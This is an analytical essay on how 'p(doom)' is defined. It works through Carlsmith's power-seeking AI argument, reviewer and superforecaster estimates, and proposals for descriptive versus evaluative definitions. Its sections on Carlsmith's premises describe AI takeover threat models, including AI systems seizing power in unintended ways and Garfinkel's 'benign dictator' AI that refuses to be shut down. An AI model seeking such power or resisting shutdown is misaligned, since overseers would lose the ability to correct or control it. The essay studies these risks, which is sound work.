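Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of decision theory gives the correct badness. It defines the desirability of something that could happen in several ways as the average desirability of those ways, weighted by how likely each would be if the thing happened. After the forecaster changes her mind, a third of her doom is A, with a loss of 1, and two thirds is C, with a loss of 0.6. The average loss is about 0.73, and 30% × 0.73 gives the correct 22%. Before the change, doom consisted only of A, so the same method gives 10% and leaves out the 8% she expected to lose in C. She would have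 to add that separately, because a future above the threshold can still be a loss.

The badness of doom therefore can't be constant. If the forecaster shifts 5 percentage points of probability from A to C, her p(doom) stays at 30%, but the average badness of doom falls to about 0.67 because C, the milder outcome, now makes up more of that 30%.

Savage's theory also requires people to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that matters to them. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade this weekend" has to become "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". Similarly, "AIs are in control" is too vague for anyone whose judgment depends on whether the AIs can feel or whether the humans agreed to it.

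### Words that describe and judge at once

The definition "AIs or rulers kill or oppress people" is hard to classify as descriptive or evaluative, because calling a government oppressive both describes how it treats people and condemns that treatment. This makes "oppressive", like Bales's "domination", a thick concept, a term the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. Other examples are "cruel", "generous" and "selfish". Calling an act selfish implies that someone put themselves ahead of others, whereas thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" are used to evaluate something while giving little description of it.

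In ordinary use, "doom" is also a thick term. It means an end that is both terrible and final, so neither a brief disaster nor a peaceful retirement qualifies. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether one can separate the description in such a word from the judgment.

Philippa Foot argued that a description can sometimes be enough to establish a judgment. Someone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. One might similarly argue that if no humans are left, that is doom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out a common reply. A person can agree that an act is an overt sexual display but refuse to call it lewd because they see nothing wrong with it. Successionists can likewise agree that no humans will be left and refuse to call it doom. If a questionnaire stipulates that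 "doom" means extinction, they can still give a probability, but they are using the word without endorsing the judgment it usually expresses.

John McDowell doubted that an outsider who didn't understand why a community condemns certain acts could learn to predict which new acts it would condemn. If this is true of "doom", no list of events will capture everything a person would call doom. A list drawn up today might not mention a world of uploaded humans, and only someone who understood the person's values could tell whether they would call it doom. This matters little for the seven test futures, since we can ask people about each one, but it is a more serious problem for a definition that has to cover whatever happens over the next century.

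Even "risk" may be a thick concept. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on Phil-RISK, a research project funded by the European Union, the concepts of risk and safety combine facts with evaluation, and no purely descriptive concept can replace them. The project also concluded that this doesn't undermine their objective aspect. For example, a bridge can really be unsafe, although calling it unsafe also involves a view about which harms matter.

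### Mixed claims

To test the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being, researchers have to decide what well-being is, and they might choose pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or good functioning. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls this a mixed claim, which is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. "Building superintelligence would probably cause doom" is a mixed claim if the speaker defines doom evaluatively.

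One way to remove the value judgment, based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to make the claim conditional. Researchers would say that if well-being is satisfaction with life, then commuting lowers it, without saying whether well-being is satisfaction with life. Each row in the table of five definitions is a similar conditional statement about p(doom), such as "if doom means that no humans are left, its probability is 25%", and Ruth and Ivan can both accept all five.

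Alexandrova thinks this only moves the value judgments elsewhere. Nobody can list every conception of well-being that people have held, so researchers have to choose which to include, partly by their own values. The table also leaves things out, since it has no row for futures with a great deal of suffering. Value judgments also come up repeatedly during the research, as they do when a forecaster has to divide 50% between F and G. She adds that researchers learn about values from studying facts, and that leaving all such choices to philosophers or the public would waste that knowledge.

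These are good reasons not to call the whole table value-free, but its rows are just as useful for seeing how much the definition matters. Alexandrova recommends checking whether a mixed claim holds on all the main conceptions of the value. If it does, we don't need to settle the disagreement about values. The first forecast fails this check badly, but the forecast with only A and G passes because its p(doom) is 25% on all five definitions.

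She warns that when a claim fails, experts may impose a standard that the people concerned have good reason to reject, or may not notice that they have chosen a standard. As an example of the second danger, she recalls an economist at the British Treasury who insisted that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" A forecaster who has always taken doom to mean control by AI, and has never met anyone who uses the word differently, could make the same mistake.

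### Banning the word "doom"

William James describes people arguing over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel, on the trunk, keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. James pointed out that the answer depends on what "go round" means. The man goes round the squirrel in the sense that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of passing behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

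In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for such cases. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a part of their original disagreement that they can still state. If they find one, the dispute was not just about words; otherwise, it probably was. They can also replace the word with numbered versions, one for each meaning, and see whether they still disagree about any claim that uses one of them.

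Suppose Ruth and Ivan assign the same probability to each of the seven futures, but Ruth uses the low threshold and reports a p(doom) of 13%, while Ivan uses the high one and reports 75%. They would discover that they agree if they went through the futures without using the word "doom". They would also agree if they defined doom₁ as A or E and doom₂ as any future except G, since both would give doom₁ a probability of 13% and doom₂ a probability of 75%.

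They still disagree about something, though, and the 62 points between them divide into three parts:

- F accounts for 25 points. Both value it at 0.005, and they differ only over whether that is low enough to count.
- B accounts for 7 points. Ruth thinks it is as good as G and Ivan thinks it is worthless, so they would disagree about it with either threshold.
- C and D account for 30 points. Ivan counts them only because he both places little value on AI lives and uses the high threshold.

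The disagreement about F may be purely verbal. To find out, Ruth and Ivan could each say what they would give up to turn F into G. If their answers match, they differ only in their choice of word. If Ivan would give up far more than Ruth, their thresholds reflect a real difference in priorities that the numbers they wrote down for F didn't capture.

Ivan and Ruth can easily state their disagreement about B with the word "doom" banned. Ivan can say that people ought to make great sacrifices to prevent B, and Ruth can deny this. If they also ban "ought", "good", "bad" and every other moral word, they will eventually be unable to state their disagreement. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock. He thinks the people in them have reached a concept so basic that nothing simpler can express it, so he doesn't conclude that moral disputes are verbal.

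By contrast, Ruth and Ivan would disagree about facts if Ruth gave B a probability of 7% and Ivan gave it 30%. They could then argue about how AI companies train their systems, whether those systems would have a reason to kill people, and whether anyone could stop them. Evidence could in principle change either person's mind, and they could make a bet with a deadline.

Disagreements about consciousness are harder to classify. Two people might agree on everything the machines in A and B do, and on every detail of how they work, but disagree about whether the machines feel anything. Chalmers thinks this is a real disagreement about the world, and that it may also be bedrock. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a system can do, any further question about its consciousness is empty. On his view, A and B can differ only if their machines also differ in what they can do.

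Some arguments about doom are not about its probability. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists the reasons speakers give in disputes about AI risk. Five speakers said that other catastrophic threats outweigh the existential risk from AI, and four said that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or distracts from more concrete problems. A person could accept the second point and still have a high p(doom), because people can respond badly to a well-founded fear. Two other speakers rejected any estimate of p(doom), arguing that a valid probability requires past occurrences and known mechanisms. They would object to all seven of the forecaster's numbers, however "doom" was defined.

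Even a purely verbal dispute can be worth having. Chalmers gives the examples of "torture" and "terrorism", where a philosopher can easily distinguish several meanings but the public's attitude to an act may depend on whether the word applies. "Doom" has some of the same effect. Ruth and Ivan could agree about F and still have good reason to argue about whether a headline should call it doom, because readers will picture people dying.

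## Forecasts that ask the value question separately

Most people who publish a p(doom) give a single number, which doesn't show how much of it comes from their forecast and how much from their values. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) mostly separated the two by giving one probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and another that this would be an existential catastrophe. Reviewers and superforecasters have since answered the same questions, so we can see which answers explain the differences between their estimates and his.

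### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans succeed, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Its six premises are about what will happen by 2070. The percentages are Carlsmith's 2021 estimates of how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true.

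1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth (65%).
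5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, and multiplying that by 95% gives a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe. The 5.4% corresponds to P in the threshold formula with doubt about values, and the 95% corresponds roughly to q.

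In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5.1% to more than 10%. Becoming certain that disempowerment would be a catastrophe would have raised it only to 5.4%, so a change of mind about values can't explain the increase.

He calls his numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Lowering the estimate from 5% to 1% by changing only the catastrophe premise would require cutting that premise's probability from 95% to about 19%.

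In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises to check whether the number of steps affects the result. The last premise is that AI systems "will disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", and he gives it 20%. The total is still about 5%, but a reader can no longer separate the forecast from the value judgment.

### Why he chose 95%

Carlsmith loosely follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe but invites readers to substitute their own. Two people who answer the catastrophe premise differently may therefore differ in their threshold for catastrophe as well as in their values.

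Carlsmith acknowledges that disempowerment would be much less bad if the AI systems that took over were likely to create a good future. He doubts one argument for expecting this, which is that all sufficiently intelligent minds will arrive at similar goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right. If someone built an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good" and "right".

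Intelligent agents might also learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to evaluate, but he notes that intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities. He thinks it would be unwise to depend on such incentives once AI systems are much more powerful than people. He mentions that the systems might be conscious, happy or partly aligned, but he doesn't examine these possibilities. He also says he hasn't thought very much about the catastrophe premise.

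The 95% applies only to disempowerment that humans didn't intend. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, and that some of them may have just claims to political rights. He bases his argument on the need to avoid losing control before people understand the options well enough to choose among them, not on a human right to rule the systems people build. His answer therefore doesn't apply to future D, in which humans freely hand over the world. It also leaves out future E, a human dictatorship, and future F, a disappointing civilisation under human control, because AI systems don't seize power in either.

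### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers for their own probabilities. Nine of the twelve whose answers are public gave a clear figure for all six premises. In the table, each reviewer's chance of disempowerment is the product of their answers to the first five premises.

| Reviewer | Chance of disempowerment | Chance that it would be a catastrophe | Overall estimate the reviewer gave |
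|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 1.0% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous | 3.2% | 70% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 0.5% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 4.4% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Levinstein | 13% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 32% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 9.2% | 98% | 9% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 98% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest estimate for catastrophe is about twice the lowest, while the highest estimate for disempowerment is about two million times the lowest. Kokotajlo and Thorstad both answered 98% on catastrophe, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 65% and Thorstad's is close to zero.

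Thorstad has listed several ways to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, but he evidently doesn't find them convincing enough to lower his own figure much. He doubts that AI systems would seek that much power. In his paper, he points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks an argument that AI systems would take over has to show that they would lack such scruples.

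Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the lowest of the nine answers on catastrophe, and he offers two reasons in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). The first is that he expects people to fight hard against an AI system with terrible goals, and to win. A system that does take over is therefore more likely to have goals that are only slightly wrong, so that people didn't much mind. He imagines an AI that maximises economic output, a fairly good proxy for human welfare, but neglects opera. He compares the typical result to a disfavoured political party winning power.

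His other reason is that the AI's values might be better than ours. Evolution is crude, but it produced humans with a sophisticated morality, and he sees no reason why training couldn't do the same for AI. A more intelligent system might even be more likely to know what is right.

Carlsmith disagreed with both in replies he wrote into the review. He thinks that if AI systems have disempowered humanity, it is most likely because people wanted to stop them and couldn't. He also expects that an AI pushing economic output to extremes would break the link between output and welfare. He worries about goals that have nothing to do with what people care about, rather than evil goals like those of the Nazis, whom Aschenbrenner had used as a comparison. He asked whether Aschenbrenner really expected a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to end up with something like human morality.

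Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also expect different things of humans. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI maximising output might do better than present society, for instance because it would be more likely to settle space. Carlsmith is more optimistic about what people would do with the future, so he thinks there is more to lose.

This disagreement about catastrophe still explains little of the difference between their overall estimates. If Aschenbrenner had accepted Carlsmith's 95%, his overall estimate would have risen from about 0.5% to about 1%, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%.

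Ben Garfinkel gives other reasons for his 75% in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Competition might push all digital minds towards the same traits, whether or not anyone learns to align them. If so, losing control would matter less, because humans couldn't have steered the outcome anyway. Garfinkel also imagines an AI resembling a benign dictator, which cares about human welfare and inequality but won't let anyone shut it down. If people's values are likely to get worse over time, the current generation might be better off having accidentally created such a system.

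Garfinkel adds that humans might never give up power willingly, even when they should. They might enslave AI systems, keep their numbers far too low, or create systems that suffer. In those cases, accidentally losing control could be morally better than keeping it. Tarsney similarly argued that humans in these scenarios may have been wrong not to empower the AI systems voluntarily. These arguments resemble those of the successionists, but Garfinkel and Tarsney still think disempowerment would probably be a catastrophe.

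### Twenty-one superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters almost the same questions in 2022. Ten of them were also AI experts. Carlsmith discusses the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

The forecasters first worked alone. Their answers on catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of 76.5%, but few were near the median. Of the 20 who gave a clear figure, nine answered 95% or more and seven answered 20% or less. The median was 20% among the AI experts and 96.5% among the others. With ten answers in each group, the difference could partly be chance, and the two groups may also have interpreted the question differently.

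The company then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and more superforecasters joined. In a final round in May 2023, the group's median on catastrophe was 40%. If most answers lie near the two extremes, a median can shift this far when only a few people change their minds. If three of the nine forecasters at the top of the scale had moved to 20%, the original median would have fallen from 76.5% to 35%.

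| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, median | Superforecasters in May 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| First five multiplied | 5.4% | 1.2% | 0.52% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.21% |
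| Overall estimate given directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build powerful planning systems and find them hard to align, but they were much more confident than he was that people would then keep the damage under control.

### How much of the gap is about value

Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% is about 25 times the 0.21% that the May 2023 medians imply. The catastrophe premise contributes a factor of about 2.4 (95 ÷ 40), and the other five premises together contribute a factor of about 10 (5.4 ÷ 0.52). So most of the gap comes from different expectations about what AI systems will do and whether people can stop them. The disempowerment premise contributes the most, with Carlsmith's 40% being eight times the group's 5%.

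Ratios are a better comparison here than percentage points because they don't depend on which answers change first. If Carlsmith adopted the group's 40% on catastrophe but kept his answers to the other five premises, his estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.2%. That is 60% of the distance to the group's 0.21%, which makes values look like the main cause of the difference. But if he first adopted the group's answers to the other five premises, his estimate would fall to 0.5%, and the change on catastrophe would then remove only another 0.3 points, or 6% of the original distance. In either order, the change on catastrophe lowers his estimate by a factor of 2.4, and the other five changes together lower it by a factor of 10.

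The calculation has a weakness, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the next. When the group estimated the chance of all six premises together, its median was 1%, nearly five times the product of its separate medians. If that 1% and the 40% on catastrophe are both right, the chance of disempowerment is 1% ÷ 40%, or 2.5%. Carlsmith's 5.4% is then only 2.2 times as high, and the catastrophe premise, with its factor of 2.4, accounts for slightly more than half the gap.

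The answers that individuals gave while working alone avoid this problem. For each of the 20 forecasters who gave all the figures, multiplying their first five answers gives a chance of disempowerment. The median of these chances is about 0.18%, compared with 1.2% from multiplying the medians. Carlsmith's 5.4% is 30 times the 0.18% median, while his 95% on catastrophe is only 1.2 times the forecasters' median answer. Eighteen of the 20 gave disempowerment a lower chance than he did. For three of those 18, the catastrophe premise contributes more to the gap with Carlsmith than the other five premises combined.

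One of the three, an AI expert, gave answers that imply a 4% chance of disempowerment, not far from Carlsmith's 5.4%, but only a 20% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. This forecaster's overall estimate is therefore 0.8%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.1%. Nearly all the difference comes from the question of whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so values can matter a great deal in a particular case. Another forecaster gave the same 95% as Carlsmith on that question, but only about a 0.1% chance of disempowerment. Someone who saw only the two forecasters' overall estimates, 0.8% and 0.1%, would probably conclude that the first was closer to Carlsmith's view of AI takeover in every respect.

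### Possible misreadings

Forecasters were supposed to assume that AI had disempowered humanity and then estimate how likely this was to be a catastrophe. Some may instead have estimated the chance of a catastrophe without that assumption, which would produce a much lower number. One superforecaster gave 10% for the catastrophe premise but 15% for all six premises together. That is impossible if the 10% assumes the other five, because the chance of all six being true can't exceed the chance of the last one given the rest. This person is another of the three for whom the catastrophe premise seemed to matter most, so at least one of those cases may be a misunderstanding.

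Another superforecaster's review was so unclear on this point that Carlsmith recorded the answer as either below 0.5% or 5%. One of Open Philanthropy's anonymous reviewers gave a figure far below 0.1% and may also have misread the question. If several of the low answers are mistakes, the group's 40% overstates how many superforecasters would find disempowerment tolerable.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also bias the overall estimate. People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, and may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing makes estimates of the risk too low. Someone thinking about how to avoid disaster may picture one dangerous system and forget that safety requires that nobody anywhere builds and releases one. Lifland would start from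 the conditions for success.

Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a nearly optimal future would be too broad a question for his purpose. It would have to cover mediocre outcomes without any obvious catastrophe, as well as people misusing aligned AI. It would therefore bring test futures E and F into the forecast, along with the disagreements about how good a future has to be.

The superforecasters also answered a question that, unlike Carlsmith's, didn't ask about value separately. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct, or have its potential drastically curtailed, because it lost control of AGI. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, so the combined probability is about 2.4%. This is higher than the group's 1% partly because the deadline is 130 years later. It doesn't show how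 many forecasters would count future C as a drastic loss of potential.

Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of AI risk after the study, but he didn't move far towards the group's figure. The written arguments he had read hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He had another reason not to defer to them on catastrophe, because he considers it largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. That seems fair, since skill at predicting events such as elections doesn't make someone an authority on whether AI minds are worthy successors.

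### Values in the forecast and facts in the value judgment

The catastrophe premise depends on facts as well as values. Aschenbrenner predicts that systems that are only slightly misaligned could take over, and that training might produce good values. Doubts about whether the systems would be conscious also belong in this step. Two forecasters with identical values could still answer 50% and 95% because they expect different AI systems to be in charge. The factor of 2.4 therefore includes some disagreement about facts.

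Values also affect the disempowerment premise. Garfinkel said he wasn't sure what "permanent disempowerment" covered, beyond clear cases such as AI killing or imprisoning everyone. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that he would tend to count the emulations as human. If they weren't, he said, whether humans had been disempowered would depend on how far people had intended the change.

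He did count worlds as disempowerment if humans lose the resources to pursue their ends, especially on a cosmic scale, even if nobody persecutes them. On that reading future C is disempowerment, even though the people in it live well. But he was inclined not to count Garfinkel's benign dictator if humans could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished. Bales thinks the label fits better the worse the arrangement is, and a forecaster may likewise find it hard to decide what counts as disempowerment without first deciding what would be bad.

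Suppose two forecasters both expect future C and think it would be fine. One says that humans there aren't really disempowered and gives the disempowerment premise a lower probability. The other agrees to call them disempowered and gives the catastrophe premise a lower probability. Their forecasts and values are the same, but only the second forecaster applies those values in the catastrophe premise, as Carlsmith intended.

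In his review, for example, Aschenbrenner wrote that his 20% for disempowerment mostly covered catastrophic cases and left out subtle ones. He said he would have put a lower probability on catastrophe if he had counted the subtle cases. The 20% therefore includes some of his value judgment, and his 50% understates how harmless he thinks disempowerment could be.

If the superforecasters did the same, values could explain much more of their gap with Carlsmith than a factor of 2.4. In the extreme case, the whole factor of eight on disempowerment would also be about values, bringing their contribution to a factor of 19 and leaving only about 1.3 for everything else. That case is very unlikely, because there are obvious factual reasons to doubt that $1 trillion of damage would grow into permanent control of the world. Carlsmith notes how much larger the second event is than the first. Still, the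 estimate of 2.4 depends on forecasters having judged the steps separately, and at least one careful reviewer didn't.

### Asking people what they would call doom

An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum was more direct. Readers chose, from eleven scenarios, the mildest one they would still call doom. The scenarios ranged from mass suffering and extinction to a world in which every group becomes much better off but inequality grows. In one between these extremes, an AI keeps a thousand humans alive on a space station. In another, close to future C, AI takes control without bloodshed and gently prevents people from settling space, while human welfare rises rapidly.

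Twenty-one people answered the poll, and about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. The poll's author did count it, because losing the chance to settle space would greatly reduce the expected value of the future.

The poll also asked for probabilities. The median forecast was 15% for AI causing mass loss of life and 15% for AI disempowering humanity without mass loss of life. The median p(doom) was also 15%, which fits the finding that most respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. Someone who gave both median forecasts would have a p(doom) of 30% if they counted disempowerment, double what it would be if they didn't. These figures are very rough, since only twelve people answered the question about mass death and between five and seven answered the others, so the three medians come from different groups.

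The poll's respondents and Carlsmith's nine reviewers were judging different things, so their answers may conflict less than they seem to. The reviewers' median answer was that disempowerment had a 90% chance of being a catastrophe, but Carlsmith's premise covers every unintended disempowerment, including those in which AI kills people. In most of the poll's milder scenarios, humans live well. The wording also differed, and someone could agree that a comfortable life under AI control is an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense but feel that "doom" is too strong a word for it.

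Neither the poll nor Carlsmith's questions measure how many people would accept replacement by AI. A person might refuse to call future C doom but be horrified by future B. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* can't measure this either, because its question covered only the likelihood of extinction or severe disempowerment.

### Disagreement under a descriptive definition

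A 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, suggests that people still disagree substantially about AI risk when they share a descriptive definition. If differences in values caused most of the disagreement, a shared definition of this kind should remove most of it. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields.

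The main question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. One sign of collapse was a world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year. Participants therefore didn't have to decide how much value a future must lose before it counts as a catastrophe. The concerned group still gave a median of 20%, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. These figures differ by a factor of more than 160, far more than the factor of 2.4 from Carlsmith's catastrophe premise.

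The institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much people in general disagree. But the gap does show that people can disagree enormously about AI risk even when the definition depends little on their values.

The groups were much closer on a question with a longer deadline and a broader list of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. Because the deadline and the outcomes changed together, we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap. Many sceptics may expect serious harm from AI but think it will take centuries or stop short of a permanent collapse.

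The people in Future C live well, so it would count under the thousand-year question only if the population fell sharply on the way there. Two participants who both expected Future C could have given the same answer to every question in the study, even if one thought humanity would have lost nearly everything and the other looked forward to that future.

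## Which kind of definition serves forecasting and policy

Any descriptive definition, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, lets people compare their probability estimates directly but leaves out some of what they care about. An evaluative definition reflects people's values but makes their estimates hard to compare.

### The case for describing events

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with his figure, which anyone with the same records could recalculate. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, and a better definition won't create any. But if doom means that fewer than 5,000 humans are alive at the start of 2100, forecasters at least know which event they are forecasting.

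A descriptive definition lets people with different values compare answers. Ruth and Ivan, the imaginary pair who disagree about the value of AI lives but share a forecast, both give a 25% chance that no humans will be left. A third person can use that estimate and decide for themselves how bad that outcome would be.

Being able to check the outcome also helps, though less than one might expect. Growiec and Prettner cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, including about 3 percentage points from AI. They repeat a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction ("points won't matter if everybody dies"). Checking works much better for events that leave survivors, such as an AI accident that kills a tenth of humanity.

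### The case for judging outcomes

People ask about doom because they want to know how worried to be. They can learn this from the probability that the population falls below 5,000 only if the futures it covers are the bad ones. It leaves out the dictatorship in E and could include the voluntary decline in D.

Someone could fix the list by adding dictatorship and removing voluntary decline, but they would know to make those changes only because they already had a view about what is bad. The list would also still omit any disaster that nobody has imagined, which the definition "the future loses most of its value" would cover.

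Greaves doesn't think either kind of definition is clearly better for discussion, because people with different values will disagree under both. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, perhaps including being easier to use in scientific settings that discourage openly evaluative language. She replies that researchers can keep "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term for deciding which events deserve attention, then study those events, such as AI making a regime permanent, in less evaluative terms.

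Descriptive definitions suit forecasting well because they separate the forecast from the value judgement. Readers of a published probability usually can't ask the forecaster what it means. If it is the probability of a described event, they can still apply their own values, but they can't extract the forecast from a probability that depends on the forecaster's values. The choice of definition may not matter much in conversation, where people can ask each other what they mean.

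### Dropping the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King gives reasons besides ambiguity to abandon the term. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that if they first encounter them attached to a strange claim about AI, they may reject both. Campaigners convinced the public that climate change and nuclear war were dangerous without first winning an argument about probability theory. He also thinks p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which lets critics dismiss all "doomers" when one of them argues badly.

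King would describe the exact events to listeners who understand probability, and use ordinary language with everyone else. He suggests phrases like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." That phrase describes A and B well, but it wouldn't make anyone think of C or F, where people live comfortably. Another of his suggestions, "It's risky", could cover any future the speaker dislikes. Dropping the number removes false precision, but listeners may still misunderstand which futures the speaker means.

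A commenter wanted to replace existential risk with measurable quantities, such as the probability that world population, economic output or a democracy index falls by a given amount. The commenter pointed out that most people would call a painless end to everything an existential catastrophe, but a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would consider it ideal.

These measures work better on some of the test futures than on others. A fall in population would register A, B and probably D, but also an ordinary decline in birth rates. A democracy index would register E, but it might miss C if humans still held free elections on their small share of the world. Economic output could rise in all seven futures, because machines could produce enormous quantities of goods after everyone was dead. None of the three would reliably register F, where people are free and comfortable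 and the loss is what they never achieve.

### The "dumb meme" dispute

In 2026 a writer on LessWrong called p(doom) a "dumb meme" and complained that people treat it as precise without noticing that they mean different things by it. The writer had met people who thought AI might kill 99.999% of humans but would keep a few thousand alive, and therefore put their p(doom) at about zero. Listeners may also take a low p(doom) to mean that there is no need to slow down, even when the speaker's estimate is low because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down.

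The host of Doom Debates, an interview show that asks every guest for the figure, accepted part of this. He said that if nearly everyone answered between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests reject the question or give something like 0.1%. He recalled a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave more than 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who gave less than 0.1%. Hearing those numbers made their disagreement about policy much clearer to him.

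*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends a similar use. If an employee of an AI company gives a p(doom) below 1%, the author assumes that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments, and explains them. If the employee says 80%, the two can go straight to discussing what the employee should do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides some evidence for the assumption about low estimates. It found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

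A gap as large as the one between 0.1% and 10% usually indicates different expectations. Different answers to the catastrophe question explained only a factor of about 2.4 between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters', while 0.1% and 10% differ by a factor of 100. But the rule fails for people who expect a few thousand survivors, and for the AI researcher who told Sigal Samuel he was "okay" with human extinction. He might know every argument and still report a p(doom) near zero. The rough figure is therefore a reasonable way to start a conversation, as long as people then ask for the reasons behind it.

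### A grid of survival and value

*Taboo P(doom)* also proposes dropping the term, and commenters suggested two ways to split it up. One distinguished human extinction in which machines without moral value replace us, or nothing does, from extinction in which machines with moral value spread a rich culture through the universe. The commenter called the first a cosmic tragedy and the second "maybe not so bad". This separates A from B but leaves out every future in which humans survive.

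The other suggestion was the four-part grid, which sorts futures by whether humans survive and whether the future is high in value. The table fills in the grid for Ruth and Ivan, who both count a future as high in value if it is worth at least half as much as G.

| | Ruth, who counts conscious AI lives | Ivan, who counts only human lives |
|---|---|---|
| No humans left, high value | 17% (B, D) | 0% |
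| No humans left, low value | 8% (A) | 25% (A, B, D) |
| Humans survive, high value | 45% (C, G) | 25% (G) |
| Humans survive, low value | 30% (E, F) | 50% (C, E, F) |

For both of them, the first two rows add up to 25% and the last two add up to 75%. Unlike a single p(doom), the rows show that they agree about extinction and disagree about value, which is enough detail for many conversations.

The grid is less useful for choosing what to do. E and F are in the same box, although preventing a dictatorship has little in common with helping a free society make better use of its resources. Ruth also puts C with G, so a reader couldn't tell that nearly half of her 45% comes from futures where AI is in control.

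### Separate probabilities and stated thresholds

Forecasters can avoid this by giving a separate probability for each outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate claims that need separate evidence. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered populations would all fail to survive or adapt. People could lose control gradually without any disaster, so a forecaster who predicts permanent disempowerment doesn't have to explain that, but does have to explain why nobody could reverse the process.

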